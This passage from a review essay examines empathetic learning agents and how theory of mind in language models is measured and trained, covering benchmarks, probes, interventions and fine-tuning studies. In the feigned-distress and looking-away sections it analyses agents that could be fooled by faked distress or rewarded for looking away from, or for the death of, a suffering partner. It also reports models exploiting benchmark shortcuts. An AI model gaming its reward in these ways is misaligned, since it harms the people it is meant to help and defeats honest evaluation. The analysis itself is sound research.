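| Both cooperate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Only the agent defects | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Both defect | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Only the partner defects | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The agent does best by cooperating with a steady cooperator and defecting against a steady defector. Unlike an agent with a fixed λ of 0.6, it has a reason to stop cooperating when its partner exploits it.

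The agent has to discover this by trial and error. It acts at random for 250 rounds, then chooses the action with the best score for at least another 250, and explores again if its payoffs are still changing. Two such agents quickly learned to cooperate. When Chen and Wang paired one with an ordinary selfish learner, the selfish learner also came to cooperate, but only after a long time. The agent changed its behaviour when a scripted partner switched between cooperating and defecting, though it took longer to respond when the partner started defecting. All these results are averages over ten runs.

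Counter-empathy isn't needed for self-protection in this game. An agent with λ = 0 would also defect against a steady defector, and when Albarracin and colleagues gave their agents a negative concern for each other, the agents behaved almost exactly like selfish ones. Counter-empathy matters more in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide ten units and both get nothing if the other player, the responder, refuses. Two of Chen and Wang's agents settled on an equal split, and Chen and Wang attribute this to the responder's willingness to refuse a bad offer.

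The method assumes that every agent can see every other agent's reward, so it avoids the problem of hidden states. Chen and Wang acknowledge that this assumption is a serious obstacle to practical use and suggest estimating the rewards from partial observations.

A deeper problem is that distance does not depend on who is worse off. If the agent steadily gets 1 and its partner gets 0, λ is −1, just as it is when the partner exploits the agent. The agent would therefore be penalized for giving a little help to a partner in serious need, even if its own payoff stayed at 1. Raising the partner's payoff to 0.25 would lower the agent's total from 1 to 0.875, and the total would rise above 1 only once the partner got more than 0.5.

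LASE has a similar limitation. The Partner in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task cannot act, so it cannot help the Possessor, and LASE would have no basis for giving it anything. Both designs deter free riders by linking generosity to what the agent gets from the relationship, but neither can distinguish a partner that refuses to help from one that is unable to. To tell them apart, an agent would have to estimate what its partner could have done as well as what the partner needed. It could then withdraw its concern only from partners that could have helped and didn't.

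### Feigned distress

An agent can see when its partner defects. A partner can also exploit the agent by faking distress, which is harder to detect because the agent has to estimate the partner's hidden state. Yoshida and Man's agents could not fake distress because their expressions always followed from their true energy.

Suppose a partner could control its expression and showed the one for an energy of −0.6 when its energy was really −0.1. With Yoshida and Man's settings of *w* = 0.5 and β = 100, and ignoring the small cost of each step, the agent would earn a reward of 0.5 for feeding an honest partner at −0.1. If the faking partner's expression improved to −0.5 after the meal, the agent would earn 5.5 for feeding it. That is slightly more than the 5 it would earn by eating the same meal when its own energy was −0.3, so the agent would feed a partner that needed almost nothing before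 feeding itself.

The agent has one built-in defence, because its reward depends on a fall in its partner's estimated drive and it therefore gets no reward for feeding a partner whose expression never improves. If the agent is still learning, it should eventually stop feeding that partner. To keep being fed, a partner that fakes distress would have to fake recovery too.

An agent that remembers past meals could also check whether its partner's distress is plausible. In the row of squares, energy falls by 0.003 per step, so a partner takes 200 steps to get from 0 to −0.6. If the agent restored its partner's energy to 0 only 50 steps ago, that energy should now be about −0.15. In the two-dimensional field, this check would sometimes fail because an accident can drop a partner's energy to −0.7 at once. An agent that ignored every implausible signal would leave injured partners to die. How suspicious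 it should be depends on how common fakers are and on the relative harm of a wasted meal and a missed emergency.

Deceivers can also discourage such checks. In *Inside Deception*, Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues (2026) try to describe human deceivers' methods formally enough for an AI system to detect them. They identified ten factors that seem to trigger hasty, poorly considered action. Their examples of emotional pressure include trust and urgency, and distress is nearly always urgent. Their work is at an early stage, and they have not tested it on agents that share their partners' states.

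LASE and the Adaptive Empathetic Learner are hard to fool in this way because they respond to actions and payoffs, not expressions. For the same reason, they would not respond to real distress.

### Keeping track of whose state it is

An agent that shares another's state also needs to tell that state apart from its own, a self-other distinction that many definitions of empathy include. Without it, the first robot in the yard might respond to the second robot's low battery by recharging itself.

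The third stage therefore has two requirements that are in tension. The agent has to represent its partner's hunger as something like its own, and it still has to identify which of them to feed.

The designers built the separation between self and other into the simulated agents. Yoshida and Man store the two energies as separate numbers, and Albarracin and colleagues calculate *G*_self and *G*_other separately before combining them. These experiments therefore don't show whether an agent could learn the distinction for itself.

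### Distress, concern and looking away

Even an agent that knows whose distress it shares may mainly want to stop feeling it. Psychologists distinguish personal distress, an unpleasant state that another's suffering causes in the observer, from concern for the other person's welfare. *The Role of Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Spouses' Support Interactions* notes that someone can experience both at once. Either can lead to helping, so helping alone does not show which of them motivated it.

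In 1981, Daniel Batson and his colleagues tried to separate the two by giving people a way out. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* describes the experiment. Women watched a monitor on which a young woman called Elaine appeared to receive electric shocks, and each was asked to take Elaine's place. Some had learned that Elaine shared their values and interests, which was meant to evoke concern, and others that she did not. Some could leave if they refused, while others would have to keep watching. *The Development of Altruism with Special Reference to Human Relationships* gives the proportions who agreed to help:

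| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine was dissimilar | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine was similar | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine was dissimilar to the participants, most helped only if they would otherwise have to watch, as one would expect if they wanted to end their own distress. When she was similar, being able to leave did not reduce helping. Batson took this to mean that these participants wanted Elaine to be better off. But leaving may not end a participant's distress if they keep thinking about someone they identify with.

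Other findings also suggest that personal distress is a less reliable motive for helping. *Attachment Insecurity and Altruistic Behavior among Chinese Adolescents* cites studies in which sympathy was associated with more helping, while personal distress was associated with less helping or made no difference if the observer could leave. In the four experiments of *Personal distress and the influence of bystanders on responding to an emergency*, people prone to personal distress responded faster to an emergency when alone, but were less ready to act when bystanders were present.

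People also avoid sharing others' states when nothing very distressing is happening. In *To empathize with a group or an individual*, Moche, Noryd and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 296 people to choose between describing the feelings of people in a photograph and describing their appearance. They chose feelings for 34% of the photographs of one person and 53% of the photographs of groups. The individuals' faces were neutral, so distress can't have been the only reason participants avoided describing feelings. Participants rated describing an individual's feelings as harder work than describing their appearance (3.6 versus 2.7 out of 5).

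An artificial agent could have an even stronger incentive to look away. Suppose it estimates its partner's drive from a camera image, and the estimate falls to zero when the partner is out of view. With the same settings as before, a partner at −0.6 adds 18 points to the agent's drive, after multiplying by β. Turning the camera away removes all 18 points in one step, whereas feeding the partner removes only 5.5. Looking back would add the 18 points again, so the agent would learn not to. If the estimate also fell to zero when a partner died, the agent would be rewarded for the death.

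A designer could keep the agent from getting relief by looking away if its drive depended on what it believes about its partner, whether or not it can see the partner. An agent that knows energy falls by 0.003 per step would keep raising its estimate of an unseen partner's hunger. This is closer to concern, because the drive falls only when the agent believes that a change has helped its partner. The agent still has an incentive to avoid learning bad news or to interfere with its own estimate.

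Yoshida and Man's simulations did not let agents escape in this way. In the food-sharing task, the Possessor could only eat or pass food. In the field, an agent could walk away from its partner, but the simulator still added the partner's true energy to its drive. The coupled agents resemble the participants who had to keep watching Elaine, so the agents' helping does not show what they would have done if they could escape.

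A version of Batson's experiment for artificial agents would add an action that lets an agent block its view of its partner. One group of agents would share only the distress they could currently see, and another would share the distress they believed their partner felt. If the distinction holds for machines, the first group should help much less once they can look away, while the second should help about as often as before.

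## How can one test whether a hidden state has been modelled?

An agent needs some estimate of a partner's hunger before it can share that hunger. Correctly predicting the partner's behaviour is only weak evidence that the agent has such an estimate. For example, the observer that watched a robot in Columbia's arena might only have learned that robots don't drive through boxes. Language models raise the same problem, because their training text includes many false-belief stories and their answers. *ToMBench* (2024) compares this worry to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.

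Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish between whether a model gives the same answers about minds as people do and whether it reaches them by a similar computation. They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, which an animal passes if it sees a red dot on its reflection and touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising itself.

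### A false-belief item that a shortcut solves

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. When John comes back, he should think the cat is in the basket, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer a probability of 98%.

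A model could answer correctly without representing John's belief, by naming the container the cat is no longer in. Ullman changed the story so that this shortcut would give the wrong answer.

| Version | Correct answer | Shortcut's answer | GPT-3.5's probability for the shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, about John | Basket | Basket | 98% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket | 99% |
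| Both containers are transparent | Box | Glass chest (replaces the basket) | 94% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Box | Basket | 97% |

In another of Ullman's stories, an accidental double space changed the model's preferred answer. He argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. A machine that gets 100 small multiplications right but cannot multiply 213 by 261 has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

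But a model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. In one of Ullman's stories, a transparent bag of popcorn has a label that reads "chocolate". Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered this story step by step and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is inside. This could still count as a failure of theory of mind, since theory-theorists include the link between seeing and knowing among the rules people use to understand minds. Hu and colleagues point out that people do worse on such altered stories too, though not as badly as the models did, so researchers should test people on the same items.

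De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, in case models had trained on the published ones. They found that newer reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps before answering, coped better with the changes. They think these models find the right answer more reliably, but not that they reason about minds in a new way.

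A model can be more reliable when a test is changed without scoring higher on average. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better on theory-of-mind tests than comparable models without reasoning training. Their scores on HiToM, a test of beliefs about beliefs, rose sharply when the experimenters removed the multiple-choice options. The original scores therefore partly reflected how the models handled a list of options.

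### What four kinds of test can show

| Test | What a pass makes less likely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New partners and environments | The observer memorised particular partners or scenes | The same shortcut may work in the new cases |
| Altered false-belief stories | The observer relies on the shortcut that the change breaks | It may rely on a different shortcut |
| Probes of a network's activations | The network contains no information about the state | The network may not use that information |
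| Interventions on the representation | The information has no effect on behaviour | The intervention may have changed something else too |

New test cases are useful only if they differ from the training cases in a way that matters. Hu and colleagues praise AGENT, a benchmark in which an observer might train on scenes where an agent crosses a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The observer is then tested on scenes where the agent goes through a hole in a barrier instead of around it. The scenes look different, but the agent saves effort in both.

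New partners should also call for different responses. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, suggest measuring this by using the best reply to one partner against another and averaging the loss. Suppose each partner in rock, paper, scissors always makes the same move, and a win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best reply to rock is paper. Compared with the best reply to the new partner, paper loses nothing if that partner also plays rock, 1 point if it plays paper and 2 if it plays scissors, so the average loss is 1 point per round. If the average were 0, one policy would suit every partner, and a high score would not show that the agent had worked out which partner it had.

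A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a variable from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an input. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied probes to multimodal models, which process images as well as text. For each attention head, a component that combines information from different parts of the input, the researchers fitted

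P(belief is true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*v* · *x* + *b*)))

where *x* is the list of activations, and *v* and *b* are numbers the probe learns. They found heads in which a simple boundary of this kind separated true from false beliefs.

The choice of stories also matters when testing probes. If John is always right about where the cat is, a probe for his belief may only be detecting the cat's location. In the yard, a probe for the second robot's low battery should work whether the evidence is slow driving or a long time since the last charge. If it works only when the robot is slow, it may be detecting speed.

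Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by changing its activations and checking how its output changes. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* describes experiments with two probes, one for the belief of a story's protagonist and one for the belief of an "oracle" who knows the true situation. Pushing the activations towards the protagonist's belief had little effect. Pushing them in a direction that strengthened the protagonist's belief and weakened the oracle's improved the model's answers to false-belief stories. It also slightly reduced accuracy when the protagonist was right, partly because the model gave more invalid answers.

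This is better evidence than a probe alone, because the change affected the model's answers. But weakening the oracle's belief was enough to change the model's behaviour noticeably. In a story with only two containers, a model that avoids the true location will name the other one, which is the same shortcut as before.

Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, report a similar experiment on Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. They changed its activations in a direction derived from correct and incorrect answers to belief questions, and its accuracy on 1,000 stories rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. That is still worse than guessing, which would have been right about half the time because they scored the model by comparing the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer. Their probes for interpreting the change showed more activity related to emotion and less related to analysis.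 They conclude that theory of mind in language models depends on emotional understanding, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a model with below-chance accuracy.

A more convincing intervention would change one belief and leave the others unchanged. In the Sally-Anne story, a researcher could alter the model's representation of Sally's belief from "basket" to "box". The model should then predict that Sally will look in the box, but its answers about where the marble is and what Anne believes should stay the same. A random change of the same size should not have this effect. Sanyal's lesions and sham lesion followed similar logic, but were applied to a hand-written controller whose variables were already known.

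### Benchmarks and recent scores

Most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are sets of questions about stories or conversations. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest, with 8,513 items from 46 kinds of task. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses two-sentence stories, such as one in which Mary takes a can of mouldy crisps to the supermarket till. The model must say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable.

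Two newer benchmarks require models to act. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) gives each of two players a profession and asks them to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. A chef and a fisherman might see "recipe", "net", "salmon" and "house". If each player knows the other's profession, they should choose "salmon", which suits both professions. If only the chef knows the other's profession, both should choose "net". If neither knows, both should choose "house".

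In Juneja, Lu and colleagues' *EnactToM* (2026), two or more agents do household tasks in a simulated 3D home. Each agent has private information and can send only a few messages. The researchers score whether the agents complete the task and, separately, whether they can answer questions about what the others know.

| Benchmark | Recent results |
|---|---|
| CogToM | Above 80% for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max; the median across models for questions about perception was about 20% |
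| SimpleToM | GPT-5 above 95% on what a person knows, and at least 30% lower on what the person will do |
| Word-matching game | Gemini 3.1 Pro near 100% when at least one player knew the other's profession; most other models 20–30% when only one did |
| EnactToM | Gemini-Pro completed 39% of standard tasks and 7% of hard ones on a single attempt |

The older question formats are close to saturated. When Tong and colleagues averaged 22 models' scores on each question, the averages for established tasks clustered between 90% and 100%. Many of their new tasks were harder. The perception questions had four options, so a score of 20% is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The models may have been systematically describing what they could infer about the scene instead of what the character could see, or some of the questions may be faulty.

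GPT-5.1's overall score may also be inflated. The model generated most of the questions, and Tong and colleagues revised or dropped questions when its answer differed from the annotators'. This may have made the remaining questions easier for it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar advantage, because it wrote the scenarios for the word-matching game. The number of games also implies that each model played with a copy of itself, so a player could use itself as an exact model of its partner. Playing with a partner that has different word associations would be a harder test. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled when neither player knew the other's profession, unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most failures in that condition happened because at least one player chose a word that suited its own profession.

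EnactToM's hard tasks are difficult partly by design. When generating them, the researchers drew 90% of the example tasks from ones that a group of current models had failed. Two of those models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3.2, were also among the seven they tested. The tasks were possible, since the agents could complete each one when they had all the private information, but none of the seven models completed any hard task on all three attempts.

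Multimodal benchmarks also require a model to work out from images what someone has seen. MMToM-QA, for example, combines video and text about a person looking for objects at home. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* used it to check whether its probes also worked outside the simple grid worlds used to develop them.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

Riemer and colleagues call most existing benchmarks "broken" because they test only what a model can predict about others. They call this ability literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to a partner's behaviour functional theory of mind. They measure the second by regret, the reward an agent loses by not giving the best reply:

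regret = Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

Here *r*\*ₜ is the reward from the best reply in round *t*, and *r*ₜ is the reward the agent received.

Their simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always made the same move. They compared language models with a small program that learns from experience how well each move scores. An agent that chose at random would have an average regret of 1 point per round.

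| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

LLaMA-2 could predict that its partner would play rock again, yet it chose its own moves almost at random. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generally played very well but was much worse at predicting its partner's moves when asked. It did not play well in the prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner, where it predicted 89% of moves but had a regret of 4.79 per round, compared with 0.25 for the small program.

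These results show that an agent can predict its partner well and still play badly, or play well despite predicting badly. They do not show that good play requires a model of a hidden state. The small program played well by learning which actions earned reward, without representing what its partner wanted or believed. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they care about whether an agent can adapt, not how. A researcher would still need probes and interventions to find out whether the agent has modelled its partner.

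SimpleToM shows a similar gap in a setting without rewards. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 93% of the questions about what a person knew, but only 41% of those about what the person would do and 22% of those about whether the action was reasonable. Guessing would have scored 50%. The model therefore often answered as if Mary knew about the mould, even though it could correctly answer that she didn't. The reasoning model o1-preview correctly answered 84% of the questions about what people would do.

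On EnactToM's hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63% of the questions about what others knew but completed only 7% of the tasks. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. In one, an agent revealed which cabinet to use only after its partners had put the object on the wrong one.

The 63% and 7% scores exaggerate the gap, though, because completing a task requires several correct decisions and answering a question requires only one. An agent that made each decision correctly 63% of the time would get five in a row right about 10% of the time. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro showed the opposite pattern, completing 39% of tasks and answering 27.5% of questions correctly.

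### The case for asking questions

Hu and colleagues have their own criticisms of theory-of-mind benchmarks, but they argue that a scientific test should isolate the ability it is meant to measure. A game also tests whether a model can follow a long history and compare payoffs, so a model that fails may understand its partner well but lack one of these other skills.

One of Riemer and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. They told LLaMA-3 70B what its partner would play next in rock, paper, scissors, but its regret was still 0.24 per round, three times that of the small program. The model's difficulty here was in choosing its own move, not in modelling its partner.

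Riemer and colleagues also consider the objection that some systems only advise people, who then make the decisions. They accept that prediction may be enough in such cases, but note that people often want a recommended action too. They also address the objection that "broken" is too strong a word for benchmarks that measure one ability out of several, replying that good predictions could give developers false confidence in a system that is allowed to act.

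Each side is right about a different use of the tests. The second stage of the proposal trains an agent to predict its partner's state, so asking the agent about that state is a fair test of this stage. The third stage is supposed to change how the agent treats its partner, and correct answers to those questions cannot show that it has.

### Testing for need and affect

Researchers can read a simulated partner's true energy level from the simulator, but they can't read a person's pain or loneliness directly. Most of Tong and colleagues' models scored between 80% and 95% on questions about emotion, but human annotators supplied the correct answers. The scores therefore measure how closely the models' answers match readers' judgments about fictional characters, whose only feelings are those that writers and readers give them.

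The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, in which models play characters and write down their thoughts before they speak. Researchers can then check an observer's answers against this private record. But the thoughts are written for a role, so they cannot show whether an observer would recognise real distress.

With real people, researchers can start from a known cause. They could compare volunteers who last ate two hours ago with volunteers who last ate twelve hours ago, and check whether an observer's estimates of hunger differ between the groups. They should ask some of the hungry volunteers to hide their hunger, to separate it from its expression. They could then offer food and check whether the estimates predict how much each volunteer eats. An observer that passed all these checks would have connected hunger to its cause and consequences, as well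 as to a facial expression.

Several imperfect measures can also help. Suppose researchers have an observer's estimate of pain, the person's own report, and the person's heart rate. If the three measures have unrelated errors, the correlation between the estimate and the unobserved pain is

√(*r*₁₂ · *r*₁₃ / *r*₂₃)

where *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the estimate and the report, *r*₁₃ between the estimate and heart rate, and *r*₂₃ between the report and heart rate. If these are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, the formula gives 0.8. The observer would be fairly accurate even though its estimates agreed only moderately with what people said.

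The assumption about errors would often be false, because an observer that learned from people's reports would also learn their reporting habits, such as playing down pain in front of a doctor. If these shared errors raised the first correlation to 0.80, the formula would give 0.96, even if the observer was no better at recognising pain. Researchers would therefore need at least one measure that the observer had not trained on and that did not depend on what the person chose to show.

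Sometimes the evidence is too weak for any observer to identify the state. Riemer and colleagues note that actions alone may not reveal someone's emotions, and that an observer should be judged on the information it had. If one in five people who look calm are in pain, an observer that sees only a calm face should give pain a probability of 20%. A test that accepts only "in pain" or "not in pain" would reward the observer for answering "not in pain" every time.

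## Can language models be trained to model other minds?

Yoshida and Man's simulated agents had bodies to maintain but were not trained on any text about hunger. A language model, by contrast, learns to predict text from a large collection of novels, letters, arguments and textbooks, which are full of descriptions of what people want and what they do when they can't get it. But it has no energy level that falls over time, and its only information about its partner is usually what the partner writes.

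This gives a language model a head start in predicting other minds, but the model has no obvious body to keep intact. People can also choose what to leave out of text, so a hidden need may never appear in a conversation, although the model can easily ask about it.

Lim and Yalçin contrast language models with earlier robots and virtual characters, whose designers worked from psychological theories of empathy. Language models learn sympathetic responses from data, with less control and less basis in theory. They point out that work on both kinds of system has focused on how a machine expresses empathy and set aside whether it feels anything.

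Researchers can change a trained model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the answers in the examples. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones.

### Generating stories to train on

Ordinary text is probably poor training material for false beliefs, because it seldom requires the reader to keep track of who missed what. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, therefore generated stories in which people's beliefs differ. Their program, ExploreToM, works in three steps:

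1. A language model proposes a setting, with people, rooms and objects that belong together.
2. A search program assembles a plot from actions such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact. Hand-written rules update the world and each person's beliefs after every action. If Anne leaves the kitchen before Beth salts the apple, the program records that Anne doesn't know about the salt.
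3. A language model rewrites the plot as prose, one action at a time.

The answers to the questions come from the program's records, so they don't depend on a language model understanding the plot. A human checker agreed with 99% of the answers for bare plots. Agreement fell to 89% after rewriting, probably because the prose introduced some ambiguity.

The search looks for plots that a chosen model gets wrong. It extends the partial plot *s* with the lowest value of

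*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)

where *g* is the model's accuracy on questions about the plot so far. The term *h* is smaller when random continuations are more likely to meet the researchers' requirements, such as a set number of people. The advantage over generating many plots at random and keeping the hardest was small, about two percentage points of accuracy.

Sclar and colleagues call a question interesting if its answer depends on which person it is about. In randomly generated plots, 91–95% of questions were not interesting, so a model could answer them by tracking the objects and ignoring the people. Models learned most when as many training stories as possible required theory of mind.

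Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on 79,700 examples. They then tested it on five existing benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Short stories about moved objects | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | Similar stories, with beliefs about beliefs | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | Everyday stories that link perception, belief and action | 75% | 81% |
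| OpenToM (score from 0 to 1) | Longer stories, with questions about attitudes as well as locations | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | Conversations that people join and leave | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The largest gains came on the stories most like the training data. Sclar and colleagues suggest that performance on FANToM didn't improve because its conversations can exceed 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while their training examples had at most 300. If so, the FANToM result is weak evidence about whether the model learned to reason about beliefs or only to handle a particular kind of story.

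### Do small models gain a general ability?

In 2025, two groups applied reinforcement learning to such stories and reached different conclusions. Both used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba.

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the model write 16 answers to each question and compared each answer's reward with the average. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. The program that assigns rewards checks only the format and the final answer, so bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer can still earn full reward.

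Researchers trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions from ExploreToM and Hi-ToM-style stories. The Hi-ToM training questions nested beliefs up to three deep, and the test included fourth-order questions, such as where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is. The smallest model's accuracy on these rose from 24% to 86%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter version designed for long texts rose from 18% to 94.5%.

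The smaller models improved while reasoning less. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter as its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 79%, which Lu and colleagues call "reasoning collapse". The long-text model's reasoning still tracked who knew what. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77% when they gave it this reasoning without the concluding sentence. However, supervised fine-tuning on bare answers worked about as well as reinforcement learning on these benchmarks, so a model could evidently score highly without writing out any reasoning. The fine-tuning also nearly eliminated the models' ability to do maths, which reinforcement learning left unchanged.

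In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained seven versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on a different combination of the datasets Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM. Accuracy rose steeply on the datasets used in training. On the held-out dataset OpenToM, the trained versions scored 57–62%, while the original model scored 59% when prompted to reason step by step. Training on yes-or-no questions about FANToM conversations raised accuracy on those questions from 27% to 91.5%, but did not make the model better at listing which people in the conversations knew a fact.

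Their results on Hi-ToM were stranger:

| Question | Untrained | Trained on first to third order | Trained on fourth order only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 65.8% | 73.3% | 35.0% |
| Second order | 48.3% | 77.5% | 52.5% |
| Third order | 29.2% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Fourth order | 34.2% | 94.2% | 85.8% |

A model that worked through the beliefs one by one should find deeper questions harder. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the trained models had exploited some pattern in the stories.

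Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, identified a likely rule, which is to name the place where the object was when the first person in the question left the room. Suppose Ann leaves while the beans are in a crate, and someone moves them later. The answer to "Where does Ann think Ben thinks Cara thinks the beans are?" is the crate, and adding more names wouldn't change it. This rule correctly answers 95% of all Hi-ToM questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones. The best fourth-order scores from both 2025 studies are slightly below what a model would get by following this rule alone.

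Zhong and colleagues looked for similar problems elsewhere by asking a language model to propose simple rules for answering the questions in eight datasets. They flagged a dataset if a rule beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points, or if surface features such as the length of an option predicted the answers. They flagged Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM, which include every dataset on which the two 2025 studies trained their models. Sarangi and Salam's negative result may therefore be due to the data as much as to the size of the model.

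Zhong and colleagues trained a model of the same size on OpenToM, a dataset that passed their audit, and tested it on two others. One was ToMATO, a set of conversations with questions about beliefs, intentions and emotions.

| Training on OpenToM | OpenToM | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% |

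Reinforcement learning without written reasoning reached only 78.7% on OpenToM. When Zhong and colleagues changed a detail to reverse the correct answer, for instance by replacing "like" with "dislike", the version with reasoning lost 8 points, compared with 17 for supervised fine-tuning.

So a small model can learn something that carries over to new stories, and Sarangi and Salam's general conclusion looks too strong. But the gains on unfamiliar datasets were 3 and 9 points, compared with 43 on OpenToM itself.

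Results from training on ExploreToM also differ between studies. After this training, Sclar and colleagues' model gained 29 points on Hi-ToM, while Zhong and colleagues' model lost 8 and Sarangi and Salam's lost 7. The studies used different models, amounts of data and mixtures of questions, any of which could explain the difference.

Training can also target how models predict a person's actions from their beliefs, which models often get wrong even when they identify the belief correctly. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) describes training that rewarded models for writing a short if-then rule before answering. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. The rule might be that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk,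 she will use it to make the latte. Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters averaged 74.2% across four benchmarks with these rules and 67.0% with free-form reasoning, and the rules used about half as many tokens.

The gain varied widely between benchmarks. Calculated from Oh and colleagues' results, it was about 11 or 12 points on Hi-ToM and ToMi, 4 on BigToM and 2 on OpenToM, so most of the improvement came from the two benchmarks with known shortcuts. They also acknowledge that their reward doesn't check whether a rule is correct, or whether the model used it. Rules from models with at least 3 billion parameters mostly improved GPT-4o-mini's answers, so they contained some useful information, but rules from smaller models made its answers worse.

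### Learning from conversations

An assistant has to respond to a user whose beliefs and goals it can only guess, and conversation logs don't record what the user was thinking. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, supply this missing information by simulating the user. At each turn, they first update the simulated user's state, which includes unresolved goals, lasting values and passing moods, and then generate the user's message from that state. An assistant called the Oracle, which can see the state, then writes a reply. A student model learns to reproduce the Oracle's replies from the conversation alone.

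Because many states can lie behind the same words, a perfect student would learn a mixture of the Oracle's replies:

π(*a* | *x*) = Σ P(*s* | *x*) · π_Oracle(*a* | *s*, *x*)

Here *x* is what the student sees, *s* is the hidden state, *a* is the reply, and the sum is over the possible states. This formula follows from the training method but does not appear in the paper.

Suppose two simulated users ask for a running plan in the same words, but one has a knee injury they haven't mentioned. If both kinds of user are equally common, the student learns to give the Oracle's cautious reply half the time, so it has in effect learned how likely an injury is. But it may not learn to ask about injuries, because the Oracle already knew about them and had little reason to ask. An assistant with an explicit estimate of the user's state could notice that it was unsure. Wang and colleagues mention two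 such systems. DreamCUB predicts users' utterances and beliefs, and PUMA plans using predictions of how the user's state will change.

Training on the simulated conversations raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for following users' preferences by 33 percentage points. Qwen and Llama also improved on ToMi and BigToM, with Qwen gaining 13 points on one BigToM belief task. The third model, OLMo, improved on ToMi but got worse on both BigToM tasks. Wang and colleagues stress that the simulated states are program settings, not measurements of anyone's mind. Real users may hide different things, and in different ways.

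### Making self and other more alike

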